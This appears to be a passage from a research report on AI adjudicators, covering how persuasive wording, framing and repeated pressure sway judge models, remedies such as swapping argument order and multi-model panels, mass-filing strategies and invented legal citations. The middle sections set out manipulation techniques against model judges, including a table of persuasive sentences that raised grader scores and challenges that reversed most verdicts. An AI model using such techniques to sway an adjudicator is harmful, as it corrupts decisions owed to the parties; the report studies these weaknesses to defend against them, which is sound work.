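The check doesn't catch an advocate whose case sounds better in either order, because that advocate wins both runs. Suppose one party in each of the 1,000 cases, chosen at random, has a stronger advocate. If stronger advocates win 67% of decisions, as in Gemini 3 Pro's most uneven pairing, they win 1,340 of the 2,000. Each side wins once in each of the 110 reversed cases, so the stronger advocates' other 1,230 wins come from the 890 cases in which both runs agree. They therefore win 615 of those cases, or 69%, compared with 445 in an even split.

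In general, if w is the stronger advocate's win rate and r the reversal rate, then

stronger advocate's share of the cases that pass = (w − r/2) / (1 − r).

For GPT-5-nano, with w at 63% and r at 58%, the share is 81%. The check removes decisions that depended on order, and the advocate's advantage is larger among those that remain. Some of that advantage may be legitimate.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in an experiment on maths problems. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 14B compare 100 pairs of solutions in both orders and averaged the results. One set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons, and 42% after the researchers added a sentence to each solution suggesting that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Six of the seven kinds of persuasive sentence they tried raised the win rate. A six-point difference on 100 pairs is weak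 evidence by itself, but it fits the arithmetic.

### Restating the facts and having both sides confirm them

A model separate from the one deciding the case first turns both filings into neutral, numbered statements, each with its source. If the roof's owner writes that the contractor "abandoned a family under a leaking roof", the statements would say that the contractor left the site on 1 May and that the owner reported a leak on 9 May. The parties then confirm or correct the list. Where they disagree, the list keeps both versions and marks the point as disputed. The deciding model reads the list and the legal arguments, but not the parties' own accounts of the facts.

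The AI Arbitrator already asks parties to correct its summaries, but a party checking for errors may accept a sentence that is accurate yet slanted. *JANUS* (2026) describes a scoring method that could help. A model compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact and scores it 1 if the wording favours a given goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. An institution could score its summaries with each party's goal in turn and rewrite any sentence that is not neutral.

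The best result for restatement comes from a narrow test outside law. A reader may react differently to hearing that a contractor finished 90% of a job than to hearing that the contractor left 10% undone, though both describe the same work. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this kind of framing on three models with 32 high-stakes scenarios. Presenting both complementary probabilities in one standard form cut the share of recommendations that changed with the framing from 34.2% to 6.7%.

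Most legal framing can't be corrected by adding a complementary figure. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reworded US Supreme Court cases and other material without changing the facts. Descriptions that stressed different values, such as safety or free expression, changed 40–49% of the verdicts of three small open models, while vivid wording changed only 8–10%. The researchers designed each rewording to favor the side the model had first rejected, so these rates are higher than randomly chosen wording would produce.

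Plain paraphrases, which the researchers compared with the value-laden versions, changed 19–25% of the same models' verdicts. A neutral restatement is also a paraphrase, so it can unintentionally change the verdict. The operator should therefore produce several restatements of a test case and check that they all lead to the same verdict.

The list of issues needs the same care as the facts, because a model may reason from an assumption built into a question as if it were true. For example, "Why did the contractor abandon the work?" assumes that she did. *FramingQA* (2026) examines such assumptions, and its test questions include legal ones. The parties should confirm the questions too, and each question should leave open whatever they dispute.

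### Separate findings on each legal element

To win, the roofing contractor has to prove that there was a contract, that she did the work and that payment was due. The owner has to prove a defect and the cost of repairing it. The system can give the model each of these points in a separate run that contains only the relevant evidence, and require a finding with a source. Ordinary software then applies the legal rule to the findings. A sympathetic story about the contractor's finances is less likely to affect the result, because the model never has to decide who deserves to win.

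The supporting evidence is indirect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional narratives had almost no effect on models' decisions when the models had an explicit rule to apply, although small shifts appeared in emotional legal settings such as immigration. The paper compares this finding with 48 studies of human jurors whom judges had told to disregard inadmissible evidence. The effect on those jurors was about as large as a change from 50% to between 65% and 72%. The results for models seem to conflict with *AFL-Law*, in which favourable wording changed most of GPT-5.4's verdicts. They probably differ because framing has less influence when there is a clear rule than in a contested appeal.

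Asking a model to reason step by step before it gives a verdict is a weaker measure and can backfire. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, this tended to increase the effect of persuasion because the persuasive language often appeared in the model's reasoning. Judging each element in a separate run at least prevents a phrase that sways the model on one element from affecting its judgment of the next.

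An advocate may need to change only one finding, though. If framing changes each of five findings in 3% of cases, independently of the others, at least one finding changes in 14% of cases. A reviewer can see which finding decided the case and check that one first.

### Several models, with disagreement sent to a person

Several models from different companies can decide the same file independently. If their decisions differ, the case is probably close, and a person should decide it.

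*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, supports using disagreement this way. They measured how easily pressure changed the verdicts of nine models on 14 judging tasks, none of them legal, and looked for ways to predict with little compute which items were unstable. The size of the initial majority among the nine models was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.42 for asking one model repeatedly and 0.37 for swapping the order of the arguments. A panel of three would give a coarser signal than the nine models did.

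Agreement between judge models is less informative. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), two judge models disagreed on 17 of 100 comparisons. Later pressure reversed 75% of the decisions on those 17 and 43% on the other 83, so sending the 17 to a person would have removed only about a quarter of the reversals. Both models came from the same company. A more varied panel might do better, but models from different companies can still share a weakness. If every model on the panel favors the more fluent advocate, the verdict will be unanimous and no person will review the case.

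### Warning the model against persuasion

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the institution's instructions telling the model to ignore persuasive language. *Can You Trick the Grader?* is the main test of this remedy. The researchers took up to 540 maths problems from six collections, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked 14 models to score them from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive sentences of seven kinds, none of which made a solution more correct. The table covers four of the models on all six collections, giving 24 tests of each kind.

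| Technique | What the writer suggests | Tests in which the score rose | Average rise in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | My effort deserves a fair return | 23 of 24 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | You have approved such reasoning before | 22 of 24 | 3.6% |
| Identity | A judge who values logic will agree | 20 of 24 | 2.3% |
| Authority | An expert has checked this | 18 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the point | 16 of 24 | 1.2% |
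| Majority | Most people agree | 11 of 24 | 1.4% |
| Pity | I worked under hard conditions | 7 of 24 | 0.9% |

These effects are small, though a few per cent could decide a close case. The averages leave out the tests in which a technique failed. Some techniques backfired; appeals to the majority, for example, lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six collections. But combining two techniques raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by up to 10.6%, and larger models were not reliably harder to sway.

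The researchers tried the warning on Qwen 2.5 14B with one collection of problems. It weakened some techniques, including consistency and pity, but did little against identity and reciprocity. Newer tests give mixed results. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, an instruction to look past the framing to the underlying probabilities helped, but less than putting the probabilities in standard form. *Framing Matters* found that simple changes to the prompt made models more sensitive to framing. Operators should therefore keep a warning only if it helps on their own paired files.

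*Framing Matters* also proposes a method that adjusts the model's internal calculations, and reports that framing then changed fewer decisions. An institution that rents a commercial model usually cannot access those calculations. The method also ties decisions to a fixed set of values, and a court would have to justify whose values it used.

Warning the model about these techniques creates a further problem in legal disputes, where some of them are legitimate arguments. A lawyer who cites precedent is in effect saying "you have approved such reasoning before", and "an expert has checked this" may introduce the most important evidence in the case. The warning should therefore tell the model to disregard claims of approval or expertise that cite no source, and to assess those that do.

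### Giving both parties the same drafting help

An institution can offer both parties the same drafting tool, so that a tenant, for example, doesn't have to face a landlord's polished submission without help. This narrows the gap in how well the two sides argue their cases, while the other remedies try to make the adjudicator less sensitive to that gap.

Giving all advocates the same legal points, but leaving the writing to them, only slightly reduces the stronger advocates' advantage. Suttle and Lillis repeated their main experiment after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. Persuadability fell in 14 of 20 judge configurations, but no drop was statistically significant. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.108 to 0.095.

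A shared tool would also even out differences between the parties' writing. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026), the same model argued both sides of contract questions. Adding a judge model improved accuracy in all three set-ups, which is mildly encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether evenly matched advocates reduce framing effects.

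The model that drafts the parties' submissions should probably differ from the one that decides the dispute. *Jagged Judges* found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its own verdicts 70% of the time when it acted as the persuader, compared with 47% for models from other companies. Grok 4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, so the operator has to test the specific pair of models. No rule can stop a wealthy party from using something better to rewrite the tool's draft, so the tool raises the standard of the weaker side's submissions without limiting the stronger side's.

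### Pressure after the decision

A losing party may also try to persuade the system to change its ruling. Parties to an AI-led arbitration never see the draft award, but a marketplace might let a customer reply to the system that refused them a refund.

Dutta and Moharir asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. None of the 200 decisions changed after a neutral request to reconsider. But 49% changed when the researchers argued for the rejected answer, and 74% changed when they claimed that outside experts disagreed. The models' stated confidence was high for every decision, so an operator could not have used low confidence to identify the decisions likely to change.

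In a second test, the answer to argue for was chosen without regard to the model's first choice. Only 19% of decisions changed, and the models moved no closer to the favoured answer than after a neutral request. Pressure seems to have made the decisions less stable more than it pushed them towards a particular answer. That is enough to help the losing party in a two-party dispute, who benefits from any reversal.

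*Jagged Judges* introduced the "Wiggle Framework", which compares a model's first verdict with its verdicts under increasing pressure. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered 2–9% of verdicts. The researchers also repeated scripted challenges for up to ten turns, using mild doubt, a counterargument, an expert's disagreement or an invented consensus of reviewers. *Jagged Judges* reports that these challenges reversed 25–71% of verdicts, although its detailed results include rates as low as 2% for some combinations of task and challenge. When another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, 62–91% of verdicts changed. The invented consensus had the largest immediate effect. Repeating mild doubt changed few additional verdicts after the second turn, but the adaptive persuader continued to change more.

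The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader did about as well as it had on the borderline items. The study included no human comparison.

The reversals mostly made the verdicts worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56–63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under adaptive persuasion. Dutta and Moharir's figures show that this happens because most first choices are good. Where human preferences were available, the models' first choices agreed with them 68% of the time. Challenges reversed 45% of those choices and 54% of the others, so out of 100 decisions, pressure would reverse about 31 good ones and about 17 bad ones.

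The AI judge should therefore reconsider a ruling only when a party presents a new fact or names a specific error. The losing party has a motive to object whether the ruling was right or wrong, so the objection alone is almost no evidence of a mistake. A missing bank record, or a passage where the ruling misreads the contract, is something a reviewer can check. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error before changing a decision, but they did not test this.

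A party who objects to a ruling could fill in a form with either new evidence and the reason it is late, or the exact sentence they say is wrong and the document they say contradicts it. The other side then responds. A person, or a model that has not seen the ruling's reasoning, checks whether the error exists. If it does, the system decides the case again from the corrected file, without the objection or the old ruling in its input. Limiting each party to one request prevents them from changing the ruling by objecting repeatedly.

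### Costs and remaining risk

| Remedy | Time and money | Legitimate argument it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Twice the model runs, and a person for each reversal | None, since the submissions stay intact |
| Agreed restatement | Several days for the parties to check it, and quarrels over wording | Tone that is itself evidence, as in a threatening letter |
| Separate findings | A run for each element, and a lawyer to draw up the questions | Arguments about the case as a whole, or a claim that fits no standard list |
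| Several models | A run for each model, and a person for each disagreement | Little, provided the reviewer reads the file |
| Warning | Almost nothing | Precedent or expert opinion that the model mistakes for mere persuasion |
| Same drafting help | The tool, and safeguards for what each party tells it | Unusual points that the tool leaves out |
| New fact or named error | Someone to check each objection | Sound complaints from people who cannot say what went wrong |

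Human time is the main expense, so a marketplace will be tempted to settle a $30 claim by default, such as by refunding the buyer whenever two runs disagree. A buyer with a weak claim could then win just by making it look close enough for the runs to disagree. Picking one of the two results at random would remove most of that incentive, if the marketplace also lets the loser ask for a person to review the case.

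Several of these remedies work only if the respondent takes part. If the respondent never answers, the system has no second submission to put first, and nobody corrects the restatement or uses the drafting help. The system should then require the claimant's documents to prove each element of the claim, and should apply the same random checks as for uncontested evidence.

Even with both parties present and every remedy in place, a skilled advocate who selects true facts and argues them well will still win some cases that a weaker one would lose. No published test measures how much of that advantage remains when all the remedies are used together. An operator can estimate it by repeating the paired-file and persuadability tests with every remedy in place, and counting the cases that are referred to a person separately from those the system decides alone.

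## Handling large numbers of filings

A party can also gain an advantage by sending many filings, even if none of them contains hidden text, forgery or clever wording. The remedies for framing protect one decision at a time, so they don't prevent this. They can even make it easier, because every extra run and review uses resources that the institution has to spread over all its cases.

### How number alone changes outcomes

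An automated adjudicator can process the ten-thousandth filing as fully as the first, but its human reviewers have fixed hours. With 1,000 hours a month, they can spend an hour on each of 1,000 filings but only three minutes on each of 20,000. Respondents have limited time too. A small shop that receives 400 claims in a week will probably miss some deadlines, and in many systems the claimant then wins by default. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes this strategy in US debt collection, where a handful of companies bring most of the predatory lawsuits and count on winning by default.

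A respondent who answers every claim may still find it cheaper to settle. Suppose a case costs the respondent c in fees and staff time whatever the result, and the claimant has a probability p of winning an amount V. Contesting the case then costs c + pV on average, and any settlement below that saves money. If a $300 claim has a 5% chance of success and costs $500 to contest, the respondent's average cost is $515, of which only $15 comes from the chance of losing. With 10,000 such claims, the filer can bargain for up to $5.15 million.

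Filing the same claim repeatedly works when the system's answers vary. If a claim wins 5% of the time, a party who files it 20 times has about a 64% chance of winning at least once, because the chance of losing all 20 times is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, the chance of at least one win in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of winning on each try.

| Chance of winning one try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
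|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |

The calculation assumes that each try is independent and that the system may decide the same claim differently each time. A 5% success rate could also mean that one weak-looking claim in 20 is sound and always wins, while the other 19 always lose, in which case refiling would achieve nothing. An operator can check which explanation is right by running the same old files through the system several times, as in the paired-file test for framing.

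### Honest growth in self-represented filings

More filings do not by themselves indicate abuse. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the period, their share was 22.30%.

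Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The scores measured three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, certain favoured words and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before 2022, so the study subtracts the earlier rate. After ChatGPT's release, a net 13.9% of complaints written without a court form had the signs of AI drafting.

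These complaints cited more law than the others (a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4) but did no better in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of judgments in the flagged group and 8.4% in the other, but the flagged group had only 47 judgments, three of them wins. Many recent cases are still pending, so these figures could change.

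About 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs appearing in the sample for the first time, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. This counts against the idea that a few serial litigants are using AI to flood the courts. However, the study identifies plaintiffs by name and covers only the sampled cases, so one person filing under five names would count as five first-time plaintiffs. The score also cannot establish that a particular plaintiff used AI. An institution that rejected filings for sounding like AI would mainly reject people's first attempts to bring a claim.

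*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) tested whether something other than AI might explain the growth. In each of 89 federal districts, it compared the share of self-represented cases among prisoners with the share among everyone else. A change that affects both groups in a district, such as a new filing fee, cancels out of the comparison. By fiscal 2025, the share outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share among prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. It rose most in cases where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint, such as civil rights cases, where it went from 26% to 38%. It fell in social security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims.

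Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about nine in ten already represented themselves, which left little room for an increase. Outside prison, the self-represented share rose by only 5.2 points after fiscal 2022, from 11.6% to 16.8%, so part of the 6.6 points probably reflects a decline among prisoners. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot use the timing to separate the effect of AI from other gradual changes. They work for micro1, a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, but their court results do not depend on them.

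Georgetown Law's article, which responds to an earlier paper with similar findings, suggests other causes. Household debt has grown, and federal agencies now sue less often on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. The article says that hardship raised the self-represented share from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. But in Zhang and colleagues' data, which exclude five districts, the share never exceeded 12.1% between 2005 and 2022. The enforcement argument is harder to dismiss, because weaker enforcement would affect consumers and workers much more than prisoners.

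Growth in honest filings also takes up a court's time, whatever the cause. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Filings, orders and other docket entries in the first 180 days also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3 per case, and the total per court from self-represented cases rose by 158%. The cases took about as long to finish as before. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

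### Mass arbitration and the fee for each case

In US mass arbitration, the cost of each case can become the main source of pressure on companies. Many consumer and employment contracts require people to arbitrate individually and forbid class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same grievance. The company usually pays most of the arbitration fees. Companies paid little while few people pursued small claims alone, but in the late 2010s law firms began signing up thousands of claimants and filing all their demands together.

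In *Abernathy v. DoorDash*, roughly 6,000 couriers filed demands with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which charged the company about $1,900 per case. DoorDash faced a bill of more than $11 million before any arbitrator had considered the merits, and it refused to pay. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers, pointing out that DoorDash had insisted on individual arbitration. Two years later, a New York appeals court refused to block AAA fees that Uber put at about $91 million for some 31,000 claims.

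Arbitration providers have since changed their rules. Under the AAA's 2024 rules for mass arbitration, 25 or more similar demands from the same or coordinated lawyers count as a mass filing. JAMS, another large provider, set its threshold at 75. The AAA charges a flat fee to open the group, initially $8,125 for the company and $3,125 for the claimants together. The lawyers must swear that each claimant's details are correct, and a "process arbitrator" can decide preliminary disputes, such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements, before individual cases proceed. These rules postpone most of the per-case fees, so the pressure to settle comes later and applies to claims that have passed some checks.

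Companies can use procedure to their advantage too. Verizon's contract let only ten cases from a mass filing proceed at a time. In 2022 a federal judge estimated that about 2,700 customers might need 156 years to get through this queue, and refused to enforce the arrangement. A limit on simultaneous cases can protect a respondent from overload, but if the queue moves too slowly, it can also shield the respondent from almost every claim.

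### Disputes under the No Surprises Act

The No Surprises Act, a US law in force since 2022, protects patients from many unexpected bills when a doctor or hospital outside their insurer's network treats them. If the provider and the insurer cannot agree on the price, either may take the dispute to a private firm certified by the government. Each side makes an offer, and the firm picks one. The firm must consider, among other things, the insurer's median contracted rate for the service.

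Mondaq's *No Surprises Here* reports 2.56 million disputes in 2025, about 115 times the government's first estimate. Official half-yearly counts confirm the total, adding up to 2,559,375. The multiple implies an estimate of about 22,000 a year. Some sources give 17,000 instead, probably because that figure leaves out air ambulances. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* gives 679,156 disputes for 2023, so the total nearly quadrupled in two years.

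A few companies file most of the disputes. According to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the ten largest filers accounted for about 66% in the second half of 2025, and the top three (HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health) for 38%. HaloMD, which files on behalf of providers, started 19% of disputes in each of the last two quarters, Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* reports. Applying the percentages that CMS published to its totals shows how filings grew:

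| Period | Disputes started | Share of the ten largest filers | Their disputes, approximately | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 853,374 | 71% | 606,000 | 247,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,186,812 | 69% | 819,000 | 368,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,372,563 | 66% | 906,000 | 467,000 |

Over the year, the number of disputes from the ten largest filers rose by about 50%, while the number from everyone else rose by almost 90%. The strategy seems to be spreading, although some of the growth may come from ordinary practices learning how the process works.

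At first, parties submitted far more disputes than the firms could handle. Miller & Chevalier (2025) note that the firms decided only 8% of the disputes submitted in the first year, and that more than 600,000 were still waiting at the start of 2025. By the second half of 2025, the firms were keeping up with new disputes. They closed 6% more than parties started, and made 62% of their decisions within 30 business days, up from 37% in the first half.

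Providers won about 85% of the decisions in that period. If one side fails to pay its fees or make an offer, the firm must rule for the other side, and such defaults made up 17% of decisions. Providers won 90% of the defaults but 84% of the rest, so defaults explain very little of their success. The default share fell from 22% in the previous half-year, even as filings rose by 16%. This is some evidence against a simple link between the number of filings and the default share, at least among large insurers.

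Insurers accuse HaloMD of flooding the process with ineligible claims. Elevance's Georgia affiliate alleged that HaloMD had started tens of thousands of disputes in the second half of 2024 and won nearly $6 million in improper awards. HaloMD denies wrongdoing and says that insurers deliberately offer too little. Judges in California, Texas and Georgia have dismissed insurers' lawsuits, according to Olsen (2026), *Judge tosses another No Surprises lawsuit against HaloMD*. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Fourth Court Rejects Insurers' No Surprises Act Litigation Campaign*, a commentary critical of insurers, the Georgia judge held that Congress had left courts little power to review these awards, and that the insurer had not described any individual misrepresentation in enough detail. He did not decide whether the claims were improper, but he found it more plausible that the insurer habitually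 made low offers than that providers and arbitrators had conspired against it. An appeal is pending in Texas, and Elevance has said it will appeal in Georgia.

HaloMD's case became stronger in August 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled on how insurers calculate their median rates. According to Mondaq's *No Surprises Act*, the court rejected including "ghost rates", which appear in contracts with providers who do not perform the service, and excluding bonus payments, but it upheld excluding one-off agreements. The ruling supports the claim that the benchmark was too low, but it does not show that any particular filing was eligible.

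The eligibility data are also inconclusive. Insurers and other responding parties challenged 42% of the disputes started in late 2025, and the firms found 19% ineligible. Even if every ineligible dispute had been challenged, fewer than half of the challenges would have succeeded. Both sides can therefore easily create work for the firms. A high win rate may mean that doctors are underpaid, that the process is generous, or that filers choose only the disputes they expect to win.

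In June 2026 the government cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15 per party per dispute, after proposing to raise it to $150. One side's fees on HaloMD's 19% of the disputes in late 2025 would have been about $30 million at the old rate and $3.9 million at the new one. The parties also pay for the firm that decides the dispute. Holland & Knight (2026) expects the change to help small practices and rural hospitals. Tiber Creek Group's *The Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rule* (2026) warns that it could also increase the number of disputes and the backlog.

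### Seven controls and the people they may keep out

An institution should first confirm that each claimant exists, dealt with the respondent and agreed to the filing. It can contact a random sample, using addresses that did not come from the filer. If 5% of 5,000 claimants never agreed, a sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. In *Wallrich v. Samsung*, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that some 35,000 claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements with the company, because they had submitted only their demands and a list of names and addresses. Strict identity checks can exclude people who have moved, changed their name or asked a relative to file for them, so the institution should accept other proof, such as an order number and a phone call.

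The system should allow one claim per grievance, which it can identify by the parties, the transaction and the date. The No Surprises Act portal now checks for duplicates when a party files. A check based on the transaction also stops a filer from splitting a $900 claim into thirty $30 claims to stay below the amount that triggers human review. However, the check may also reject valid claims from a buyer whose replacement parcel also went missing or a tenant whose roof leaks again. These people need a simple way to explain how the second claim differs from the first.

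After a decision, a party should be able to refile only with new facts. If each try has a 5% chance of success, a single retry raises the overall chance to just under 10%, while 20 tries raise it to 64%. The No Surprises Act instead makes a filer wait 90 days before starting another dispute with the same party over the same or a similar service. A rule that demands newly discovered facts would be too strict for people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey in which federal judges and clerks reported that self-represented people often leave out material facts or bury them in a long story. The institution should therefore accept, at least once, any important fact missing from the first file, even if the claimant already knew it.

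The system should give identical files the same answer by storing each decision with a hash of the cleaned file and returning that decision if the file arrives again. Changing one comma would defeat this, so the operator should also reduce variation between runs, for example by running each case five times and taking the majority result. If the runs are independent, a claim that wins 5% of single runs would win a majority only about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 20 tries would succeed about 2% of the time. A close claim that wins 40% of single runs would still win a majority about 32% of the time. Returning a stored decision also repeats any mistake in it, so an honest claimant needs a way to have a person review it. The system must never apply one customer's stored decision to another just because both used the same template.

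Batching puts similar claims into one proceeding, which saves time and makes small claims affordable. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) caps a batch at 50 items and requires a connection between them, such as the same patient visit or service code. For larger groups, the institution can decide some test cases first and let the parties negotiate over the rest. It should choose the test cases at random, because each side would otherwise pick its best examples. If 30 of 50 random test cases succeed, the success rate for the whole group is probably between 46% and 74%. That estimate can guide a settlement, but it isn't enough to decide any one person's claim. In *Heckman v. Live Nation*, a federal appeals court refused in 2024 to enforce an arbitration scheme in which test cases could bind customers who had no chance to take part. People with unusually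 strong claims lose most from such a scheme, and everyone outside the test group has to wait.

Fees can rise with the number of claims a filer brings. A party with a 5% chance of winning $600 expects $30 from another try, so a fee above $30 makes refiling unprofitable on average. The first few claims should cost little or nothing, and winners should get their fee back. The institution should count claims per claimant, so that a consumer group helping 500 overcharged customers isn't charged as if it had filed one claim 500 times. Fees exclude poor people most of all, so an automated adjudicator should offer fee waivers. In Cohen-Sasson's recent sample, about a quarter of self-represented plaintiffs who wrote their own complaints had one. The institution should also limit the fees it charges respondents, because these fees created the pressure to settle in mass arbitration.

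The institution should limit how much of its human reviewers' time any one filer can use. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 10,000 claims, 9,000 of which come from one filer. Dividing the time equally gives each claim 36 seconds. If the large filer can use only half of the hours, the other 1,000 claims get three minutes each, but the large filer's claims get only 20 seconds each. That filer may represent 9,000 people with real grievances, so the institution should add reviewers or extend deadlines when a random sample of their claims looks sound. A respondent who suddenly receives hundreds of claims should also get more time to answer. The new federal health rule allows extensions when an unforeseen volume of disputes delays the process.

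### What volume can still achieve

These controls work best against one person refiling one claim. They are weaker against a filer who uses many names. An institution can discover this only by looking for a common source behind the filings, as Brazil's measures against abusive litigation try to do. Even if every claimant is real, a system that wrongly grants 5% of weak claims would make 500 bad awards on 10,000 such claims. Majority voting reduces random errors but doesn't help when the system makes the same mistake every time. A filer who discovers such a mistake can recruit thousands of people it applies to, and each would pass the identity and duplicate checks.

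Parties also still face pressure to settle when contesting a claim costs more than the claim is worth. Cheaper automated decisions reduce that cost but also make filing more attractive, and no published study measures which effect is larger. It is also not known how many honest people these controls would exclude. An institution can estimate this by having a person read a random sample of the filings it turned away. If 12 of 200 deserved a hearing, about 6% of its rejections were wrong. The institution can then relax whichever controls stopped those filings.

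## Checking precedents and finding arranged cases

Institutions reuse their past decisions, so a party who wins one case can also gain an advantage in later ones. A filer who collects 500 bad awards has both the money and 500 past decisions in its favour. A party can also manipulate the record directly, by citing a decision that doesn't exist or by arranging a case to produce a decision it can use later.

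### How an old decision reaches a new case

When a party cites a decision in a filing, the party's description of it becomes part of the model's input. A search program can also retrieve decisions that nobody cited. It usually converts every decision in a database into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then converts the new case in the same way and returns the decisions whose lists are closest. Developers may also have trained the model on old decisions.

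Past decisions often have no binding legal force. One arbitrator's award does not bind the next arbitrator, and a marketplace can usually depart from its own refund history. But a model may follow past decisions anyway, because it works by continuing the text it is given. If its input contains eleven decisions that dismissed similar claims, it becomes more likely to dismiss the next one, whatever the legal status of those decisions. Telling the model that past awards are not binding may not prevent this. Institutions also want some of this effect, since two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

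Human judges and their staff also use AI to find past decisions. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that legal research is the most common use of AI among US federal judges, at 30%. In addition, 39.8% of judges said that other people in their chambers used AI for research.

### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) measured how strongly GPT-4o follows precedent by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which side the precedent favored, creating four versions of the case (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

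Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not. Human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who took the same test behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, and none worked.

A model that ignores sympathy is harder to sway with a sad story. But if it follows precedent closely, whoever controls the precedents it receives has more influence over the result. The experiment used only one case, and an appeal judge should normally follow precedent. The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4o gives less weight to decisions that are non-binding or uncontested, a question that matters more for arbitration.

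University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment that tested other models on choosing which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, whereas human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. This suggests that newer models also follow stated rules closely, but the experiment did not test how they treat past decisions. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the war crimes experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

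### How often parties cite invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known count of court cases involving material that AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 by then. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

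The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the November total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin probably added about 230 of them after 2025 ended. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

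The count also misses many invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that courts overlook some fakes and don't mention others in their decisions. Most US decisions also come from state trial courts, and those decisions seldom appear in the databases researchers search. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected ones.

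Courts probably notice some kinds of error more than others. When Charlotin's total was around 1,800, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) listed about 1,500 instances of fabricated case law, 750 of misrepresented cases and 500 of false quotations, but fewer than 100 of outdated or repealed law. It is easier to expose a nonexistent case than to discover that a real one doesn't support the argument, because someone has to read the real one.

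Most of these citations were probably mistakes by people who trusted a chatbot. A false citation misleads an adjudicator just as much whether or not it was deliberate, so an institution should check every citation. But a failed check is weak evidence that the party meant to deceive.

### Does the cited case exist?

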